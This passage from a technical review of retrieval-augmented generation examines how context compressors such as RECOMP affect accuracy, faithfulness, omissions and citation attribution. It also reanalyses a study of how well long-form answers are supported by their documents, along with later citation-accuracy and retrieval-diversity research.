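| CompAct | 31.2 (49×) | 27.8 (44×) | 77.6 (50×) |
| EffComp | 36.3 (40×) | 29.0 (14×) | 79.5 (50×) |

RECOMP's abstractive compressor shortened the text the most and lost 2.5 to 6.7 points. The extractive compressor lost more on HotpotQA and NQ, even though it kept four sentences instead of one or two. Tungsununtham and colleagues give no score for Gemma without documents, so it is unclear how much of retrieval's benefit remained after compression.

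The test also put RECOMP at a disadvantage because its compressors had trained on five documents and on Flan-UL2's answers. In *BRIEF*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) give the T5 compressor's maximum input as 512 tokens, which is less than five documents usually take up. If the compressor received all 30 documents at once under that limit, it would have read only the first few. Li and colleagues avoided the problem by dividing up to 25 documents into groups of five, compressing each group and joining the results. RECOMP's scores still dropped considerably as they added documents, while those of their own compressor, BRIEF, stayed fairly steady. The two compressors' scores were closer with only five documents. BRIEF beat RECOMP on HotpotQA by 31.2 to 28.2 with about half as many words, but scored slightly lower on NQ.

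RECOMP's compressors had mixed results with newer answering models. On 500 HotpotQA questions, Tungsununtham and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini dropped from 35.8% with all 30 documents to 28.6% with either compressor. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved from 28.0% to 36.8% with extracted sentences and 31.4% with summaries. Claude's score with full documents was surprisingly low, below that of the much smaller Gemma, so its improvement may be due more to how it handled the long prompt than to the quality of the compression.

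The abstractive compressor also lost its speed advantage in this setup. Processing one question at a time, it took 2.84 seconds to write a summary, while Gemma took 1.84 seconds to read all 30 documents and answer. The extractive system took 0.93 seconds in total.

### An automatic check of faithfulness

Tungsununtham and colleagues also tested faithfulness on all 7,405 HotpotQA test questions. They asked three commercial language models whether the original documents entailed the compressed text, and counted any other verdict as a hallucination. On average, the hallucination rate was 53% for RECOMP's abstractive outputs, 34% for CompAct's and 25% for EffComp's.

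EffComp only copies sentences, so nearly all of its output must be supported by the source documents. A copied sentence may mislead out of context, for instance if "he" now seems to refer to someone else. But that is unlikely to happen in a quarter of cases, and most of the 25% flagged must be false alarms. One judge, GPT-4.1 nano, labeled 38% of EffComp's outputs as *contradicting* the documents they were copied from. Another, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, flagged 14% in total.

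EffComp's rate can therefore serve as a rough estimate of the judges' error. If the judges wrongly flag 25% of faithful texts and catch every unfaithful one, the 53% flagged for RECOMP implies that about 37% of its outputs were actually unfaithful, close to the 33% that Xu and colleagues found by hand on HotpotQA. The agreement may be partly luck, since the number of documents differed and the judges may wrongly flag rewritten text more or less often. RECOMP also returned nothing for about 12% of HotpotQA questions in the original experiments, and a judge may well flag an empty text as not entailed by the documents.

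The check does support the ranking of the three methods, since RECOMP had the lowest entailment rate with every judge. Tungsununtham and colleagues also show how such an error can lead to a wrong answer, using an example chosen to favor their system. The documents say that Ben Stein appeared in "The Mask", a 1994 film directed by Charles Russell. RECOMP's summary put him in "The Shadow", another 1994 film, directed by Russell Mulcahy, and Gemma named Mulcahy as the director.

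### What compression leaves out

A faithful summary can still omit essential information. Li and colleagues give the example question "Where did Sophia Dorothea's husband die?" RECOMP's summary identified her husband as George I and described her imprisonment, but left out that he died in Hanover, a fact given in another document.

In *RECON*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for such losses in a newer compressor, which summarizes search results for an agent each time it searches. One of them read 100 summaries for NQ questions and found that 14 had lost information that could matter to the answer. Typically the summary dropped a name, date or number, or altered a compound phrase. An agent can make up for some of these losses by searching again, which RECOMP's answering model can't do. They didn't test RECOMP, so the 14% figure doesn't measure its losses. It also can't be compared with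 the 80% for faithfulness, because it measures omission.

In *KEEP-Bench*, Man, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested RECOMP for omissions. They broke the evidence needed for each of 4,102 questions into separate statements, and a compressed text passed only if it preserved all of them. In some cases, a name could refer to either of two people, and the compressed text had to keep the facts about both. In others, a fact held only under a stated condition, or a minority view appeared in a single sentence among many paragraphs. The people and places in the first two kinds of case were fictional, so a compressor couldn't restore missing facts from parametric knowledge.

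RECOMP's abstractive compressor passed at most 1.4% of cases in any category, and its extractive compressor passed between 1.4% and 11.4%. The other two specialized compressors also stayed below 10% overall. The best general-purpose model, with 31 billion parameters, passed 66.8%.

These conditions are much harsher than those RECOMP was built for. It was trained to find enough text for one short answer, and a few sentences can hardly cover two complete chains of evidence. The general models also received instructions and examples explaining what to preserve. Still, the near-zero scores are a reason to avoid using RECOMP on questions with qualified or multiple answers, where a short answer could match the reference even when the compressed text is missing evidence.

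### Tracing answers back to the documents

Compression also creates a problem for systems that cite their sources, because the answering model can cite only the text it sees. Mody (2026), in *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, measured the effect on 944 ambiguous questions from the ASQA dataset. An open 7-billion-parameter model answered from compressed evidence and cited it. An entailment model, trained to judge whether one text supports another, then checked the citations.

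Mody checked citations of RECOMP's abstractive summaries and found a precision of 0.86 against the summaries but 0.12 against the original passages. Mody calls this "attribution laundering", in which an answer gets credit for agreeing with text that the compressor wrote, whether or not the documents support it. A simple extractive method, different from RECOMP's, scored 0.49 against the passages, about the same as the 0.51 for uncompressed documents.

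The figure of 0.12 does not mean that 88% of the citations lacked support. A summary doesn't record which sentences it came from, so Mody had to search for them. For each piece of a summary, Mody took the ten source snippets that shared the most wording with it and accepted only those that entailed it on their own. A summary sentence that combined facts from two passages would fail even if it was faithful. On average, the search found a source for only 41% of the pieces, whereas Xu and colleagues judged 80% of NQ summaries faithful by hand. The same entailment model selected the sources and scored the citations, and Mody did not calibrate it against human judgments. Scoring 200 of the questions with a second entailment model also showed a gap.

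Copying whole sentences avoids the search because the system can record where each one came from, but copying smaller units may not. LLMLingua-2, which deletes individual tokens and keeps the rest verbatim, scored only 0.10 against the passages because in Mody's setup it kept no record of where the surviving tokens came from. Although deleting tokens can make the source harder to find, *Understanding and Improving Information Preservation in Prompt Compression for LLMs* (2025) reports that answers based on text pruned by LLMLingua, a method from the same family, were less prone to hallucination than answers based on documents compressed into numerical representations.

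## The controlled study of long answers and their sources

A model's answer can depart from the documents it is given even when it reads them in full, without a compressor that might lose or distort evidence. Chen and colleagues measured how often this happens with open questions from ELI5, the Reddit collection. They compared answers from the same model given different documents, and answers from different models given the same documents. They computed automatic measures, such as length, for the answers to 271 questions, and paid annotators to check the answers to 100.

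Chen and colleagues compared three models. WebGPT is a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to search the web and write answers with citations. GPT-3.5 and Alpaca, an open model with 7 billion parameters, were trained to follow instructions but not to write from retrieved documents. Chen and colleagues had no access to WebGPT, so they used answers it had already written from documents it had found. The other two models answered without documents and with each of four sets of documents. The team also read the relevant sets for 20 questions and judged whether each set contained enough information to answer its question.

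| Document set | Origin | Average words | Sufficient (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | chosen by people who searched the web to answer the question | 309 | 10 |
| WebGPT | found by WebGPT | 388 | 17 |
| Bing | the four best-matching 100-word segments from Bing's results | 400 | 9 |
| Random | unrelated to the question | 388 | not checked |

The human-chosen documents often did not support the whole answer, because people write part of an answer from what they already know and cite sources only for the rest.

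The annotations form a dataset called SALAD, which contains 3,857 labeled sentences. Three crowdworkers judged whether the documents supported each sentence fully, partially or not at all, and marked the passages that supported it. The workers' agreement was 0.71, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. All three chose the same label for 70% of the sentences, and two of the three agreed on another 26%.

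### How much the documents supported

The table shows the share of sentences that the documents fully supported, according to the annotators and an entailment model discussed below. For answers written without documents, both compared the sentences with WebGPT's documents.

| Answers by | Documents given | Supported (people) | Supported (entailment model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | WebGPT | 95% | 91% |
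| GPT-3.5 | WebGPT | 85% | 74% |
| GPT-3.5 | human | 73% | 65% |
| Alpaca | WebGPT | 61% | 60% |
| GPT-3.5 | none | 22% | 34% |
| Alpaca | none | 23% | 32% |

The last two rows are a useful baseline, since more than a fifth of the sentences matched documents the model had not been given. Giving GPT-3.5 the documents raised the share of matching sentences from 22% to 85%. The share was lower, at 73%, with the human-chosen documents, probably because those were less complete.

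Chen and colleagues conclude that models trained without retrieval are less likely to keep to their documents, and they recommend training models with documents in the input. Their comparison can't isolate the effect of that training. Neither GPT-3.5 nor Alpaca had it, yet the gap between them is 24 points, compared with 10 between WebGPT and GPT-3.5. Alpaca is also far smaller than GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. WebGPT had advantages besides retrieval. It learned from contractors' demonstrations and comparisons, as *WebGPT* (2021) acknowledges, and it had collected the documents while working toward its own answer. The other models received the documents collected for WebGPT's answer.

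Later experiments varied some of these factors separately. Stolfo's *Groundedness in Retrieval-augmented Long-form Generation* (2024) found less unsupported content in much larger models, in models tuned to follow instructions, and when models generated text with beam search, which compares several candidate continuations. None of these changes involves training with retrieval.

*Reinforced Informativeness Optimization for Long-Form Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence for the effect of training. The researchers used reinforcement learning to reward a model for covering the facts in retrieved web pages, and its faithfulness score on a separate benchmark rose from 45.3 to 58.2. But a model trained to write notes on documents before answering scored only 30.2. Training with retrieval can help, but the result depends on what the training rewards.

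#### Unsupported but true

Some of the unsupported sentences were true. One question was how money gets from a person's pocket through the stock market to a business. The documents explained what shares are, and the answer added that you can buy them from a broker or through an online trading platform. That is true, but it wasn't in any of the documents, so Chen and colleagues classified the sentence as a hallucinated fact. Readers who want to check an answer against its sources can't verify such a sentence, even when it is true.

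### Position and order

The last sentence of an answer was almost twice as likely as other sentences to lack support. The pattern was even stronger in an existing set of annotated answers from commercial search engines.

Answers also tended, weakly, to follow the order of the documents. The correlation between a sentence's position in the answer and the position of its supporting text averaged 0.22, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Text in the second half of the documents, apart from the last tenth, supported fewer sentences. Liu and colleagues found a similar dip for short answers.

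Answers might follow the order of the documents simply because of the subject, since both may start with the basics. To test this, Chen and colleagues shuffled the documents and used the entailment model to locate the supporting text. For GPT-3.5, the correlation fell from 0.21 to 0.17 with WebGPT's documents and from 0.24 to 0.13 with the human-chosen ones. The remaining correlation suggests that order has some influence of its own. For Alpaca, the correlation rose slightly, from 0.07 to 0.08, but the annotators' labels had given 0.32 for the same unshuffled answers, so the automatic figures for Alpaca are not reliable enough to interpret.

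### Irrelevant documents

Giving GPT-3.5 random documents changed the style of its answers more than their content. The answers shrank from 219 words to 183, about the same length as with relevant documents, and became slightly less repetitive. According to the entailment model, WebGPT's documents supported 34.0% of the sentences GPT-3.5 wrote without documents and 33.5% of those it wrote with random ones. The random documents supported only 5% of the sentences written with them. Alpaca's content changed a little more, with support from WebGPT's documents falling from 32% to 28%.

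When given random documents, GPT-4 often declined to answer, so its answers averaged 37 words, compared with 480 without documents and 325 with WebGPT's documents. Declining was reasonable because the prompt asked for an answer "using information from the documents". GPT-3.5 answered anyway, mostly from parametric knowledge.

These results differ from those of an earlier experiment with the same collection. Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, built a system that led the public ranking for ELI5, then replaced its retrieved Wikipedia paragraphs with random ones when it generated answers. The quality of the answers hardly changed. Their score on ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with reference answers, fell from 24.42 to 24.20. Human judges preferred the answers based on relevant paragraphs by 40% to 33% in one setting, but preferred those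 based on random paragraphs by 37% to 31% in another.

ROUGE-L alone is not enough to evaluate long answers. Krishna and colleagues showed that repeating the question five times scored higher than two existing retrieval systems. They also measured the share of an answer's nouns and numbers that appeared in the relevant paragraphs but not in the question. The share was 34.4% when the system was given those paragraphs and 31.7% when it was given random ones, so it made little use of the relevant ones.

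They offered two explanations. At least 81% of the test questions they examined had a paraphrase in the training data, so the system could answer from what it had learned. The reference answers also shared few words with the retrieved paragraphs, which may have taught the system to ignore retrieval. Neither explanation applies in the same way to GPT-3.5, because Chen and colleagues prompted it to use the documents without training it on ELI5. With WebGPT's documents in the input, the entailment model's estimate of support rose from 34% to 74%. GPT-3.5 therefore used relevant documents but largely disregarded random ones.

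### Why sentences lacked support

Chen and colleagues examined 107 sentences that the annotators had labeled "not supported": all 17 from WebGPT and 30 from each of three other sets of answers. They report insufficient documents in 54% of cases, invented content in 72% and wrong synthesis, meaning a faulty combination of what the documents contain, in 14%. These percentages have different denominators. Fifteen of the 107 labels turned out to be annotation errors, which the first percentage excludes and the other two include. Counting only the 92 genuine errors gives:

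| Answers | Genuine errors | Insufficient documents | Invented content | Wrong synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 17 | 6 | 10 | 7 |
| GPT-3.5, WebGPT documents | 25 | 16 | 22 | 3 |
| GPT-3.5, human documents | 25 | 17 | 20 | 5 |
| Alpaca | 25 | 11 | 25 | 0 |
| All | 92 | 50 (54%) | 77 (84%) | 15 (16%) |

Every genuine error is either invented content or wrong synthesis, and both can occur when the documents are insufficient. In one case, someone asked why a video seems to go by faster the second time. The documents explained only why time passes quickly when people are busy, and the model made up an explanation that the brain had already processed the information.

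Missing evidence seems to cause a disproportionate share of the errors. WebGPT's documents were sufficient for 17 of the 20 questions checked, yet 16 of GPT-3.5's 25 errors with those documents came from questions for which the documents were insufficient. The samples are small, but they suggest that GPT-3.5 kept to its documents fairly well when they contained the answer and added material of its own when they didn't.

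WebGPT invented less, but a larger share of its errors were mistakes in synthesis (7 of 17, compared with 8 of the other 75). Chen and colleagues suggest this is because it relies more heavily on its documents. These mistakes can be hard to spot because most of the wording is copied. According to the documents in one example, explosions produce larger P waves, a type of seismic wave, than earthquakes do, but the answer reversed the two.

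### Checking support automatically

Annotating SALAD cost almost $5,900, so an automatic check would be useful. Chen and colleagues tested several existing methods on the six sets of answers in the table of supported sentences. The best was an entailment model based on T5 with 11 billion parameters, which compares an answer sentence with each sentence in the documents and keeps the highest score.

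On average the model reached an F1 of 60.1 and an accuracy of 82.6%. People, scored by comparing one annotator with another, reached 71.2 and 88.6%. Chen and colleagues write that the gap in accuracy is 15%, but the difference in their table is 6 points. Their 15% is closer to the relative difference in F1, which is 16%. Accuracy is a weak test here, because always choosing the more common label would be right 78.3% of the time.

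The F1 gap itself comes mostly from the two sets of answers written without documents, and there the scores don't seem comparable. F1 and accuracy together determine how common the target category is, since

1 − F1 = error rate / (2 × share of sentences in the category)

where the share is the average of the true and predicted shares. For GPT-3.5's answers without documents, the T5 model's scores (60.1 and 77.5%) imply a category covering 28% of sentences, while the people's scores (89.2 and 86.4%) imply 63%. The model's F1 must therefore refer to supported sentences and the people's to unsupported ones. On the four sets written with documents, where this problem doesn't arise, the averages are 58.7 for the model and 62.4 for people.

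The T5 model counts a sentence as supported if its score exceeds a threshold. Chen and colleagues gave the model an advantage by choosing the threshold that worked best on the test data itself, 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, because the dataset was too small to set some aside. *MiniCheck* (2024) tested the same model with an ordinary threshold of 0.5, on long answers that appear to come from SALAD. T5's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on supported and on unsupported sentences, was 61.8%, where guessing gives 50%. GPT-4 reached 83.1%, and the best MiniCheck model reached 85.2% with less than a tenth of T5's parameters.

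Even with the tuned threshold, the T5 model understated the effect of documents. For GPT-3.5, it overestimated support in answers written without documents and underestimated it in answers written with them, so it estimated an increase of 39 points, compared with 63 from human judgments. The comparisons with random documents rely on this model, so small differences in them deserve caution.

Human labels aren't a perfect standard either. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) compared human judges with GPT-4o on answers from 45 systems. The judges and GPT-4o disagreed mainly about partial support, and another person who reviewed the disagreements sided more often with GPT-4o.

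### Support in newer systems

Newer systems search the live web and attach citations to long reports. Unsupported statements are still common in them, though estimates vary widely.

In *DeepTRACE*, Venkit, Mao and colleagues (2025) found that citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% across systems. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) checked 761,495 citations from ten models and judged that 30.6% misrepresented their source. The rate was 12.3% for the best model, a Claude Haiku, and 42.3% for GPT-5. Most citations were either fully supported or had no basis in the source. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarizes another benchmark, on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search.

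More searching can make a model's citations less reliable. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models on research questions and found that, for the leading models, sources supported 39% to 77% of the cited statements. They then varied how many times two models could use their search tools. As the number of uses rose from 2 to 150, support fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, although the links still worked and the pages were still on topic. Part of the shortfall may come from the scoring, which applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, whether or not it was intended to cover them.

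GPT-3.5's 85% is not directly comparable with later scores, so it doesn't show that models have become worse. SALAD's annotators accepted support from anywhere in about 400 words of text, while the newer tests usually require it from the page cited. Scores also depend heavily on how strictly support is judged. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) asked models to back up medical claims with verbatim quotes. The quotes supported 37.8% of Claude Opus 5's claims under a strict standard and 99.7% under a lenient one. GPT-5 mini, an older and smaller model, scored 79.0% under the strict standard. With most models, longer claims did worse, since a single quote had to cover more.

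### Finding the missing evidence

Over half of the genuine errors in the long-answer study involved insufficient documents, and Choi's group has since worked on retrieval itself. Chen and Choi (2024), in *Open-World Evaluation for Retrieving Diverse Perspectives*, collected about 3,200 contentious questions, such as whether ChatGPT will do more harm than good, each with two or more opposing views. They tested whether the top-ranked passages covered every view. The best retriever's passages did so for 18% of the questions when the source was Wikipedia and 40% when it was a large collection of web pages. The abstract of the NAACL 2025 version, listed on the ACL Anthology page *Eunsol Choi*, gives an overall figure of 33.74%. The passages were usually relevant but often repeated the same view.

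Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single Embeddings*, trace part of the problem to how retrievers represent a question. Most retrievers turn the question into a single embedding and fetch the documents closest to it. If a question has several answers in documents that are far apart, one embedding can't be close to all of them, and training tends to place it near their average. Four existing retrievers all did worse when the target documents were further apart.

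Their retriever, AMER, produces several embeddings for each question, one after another. It searches with each and takes documents from the resulting lists in turn. On artificial data designed with widely separated targets, AMER found all of them every time, while a retriever with a single embedding did so at most 21% of the time. On real questions, the gains over a single embedding were smaller, at 4% for ambiguous questions and 21% for questions whose answer is a list. On the one-third of list questions whose target documents were least similar to each other, the gain was 145%, though from a low starting score.

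Both studies measured which documents the retriever found, and neither had a model write answers from them. More complete evidence should leave a model with fewer gaps to fill, but it also gives the model more text to combine, which could lead to more synthesis errors.
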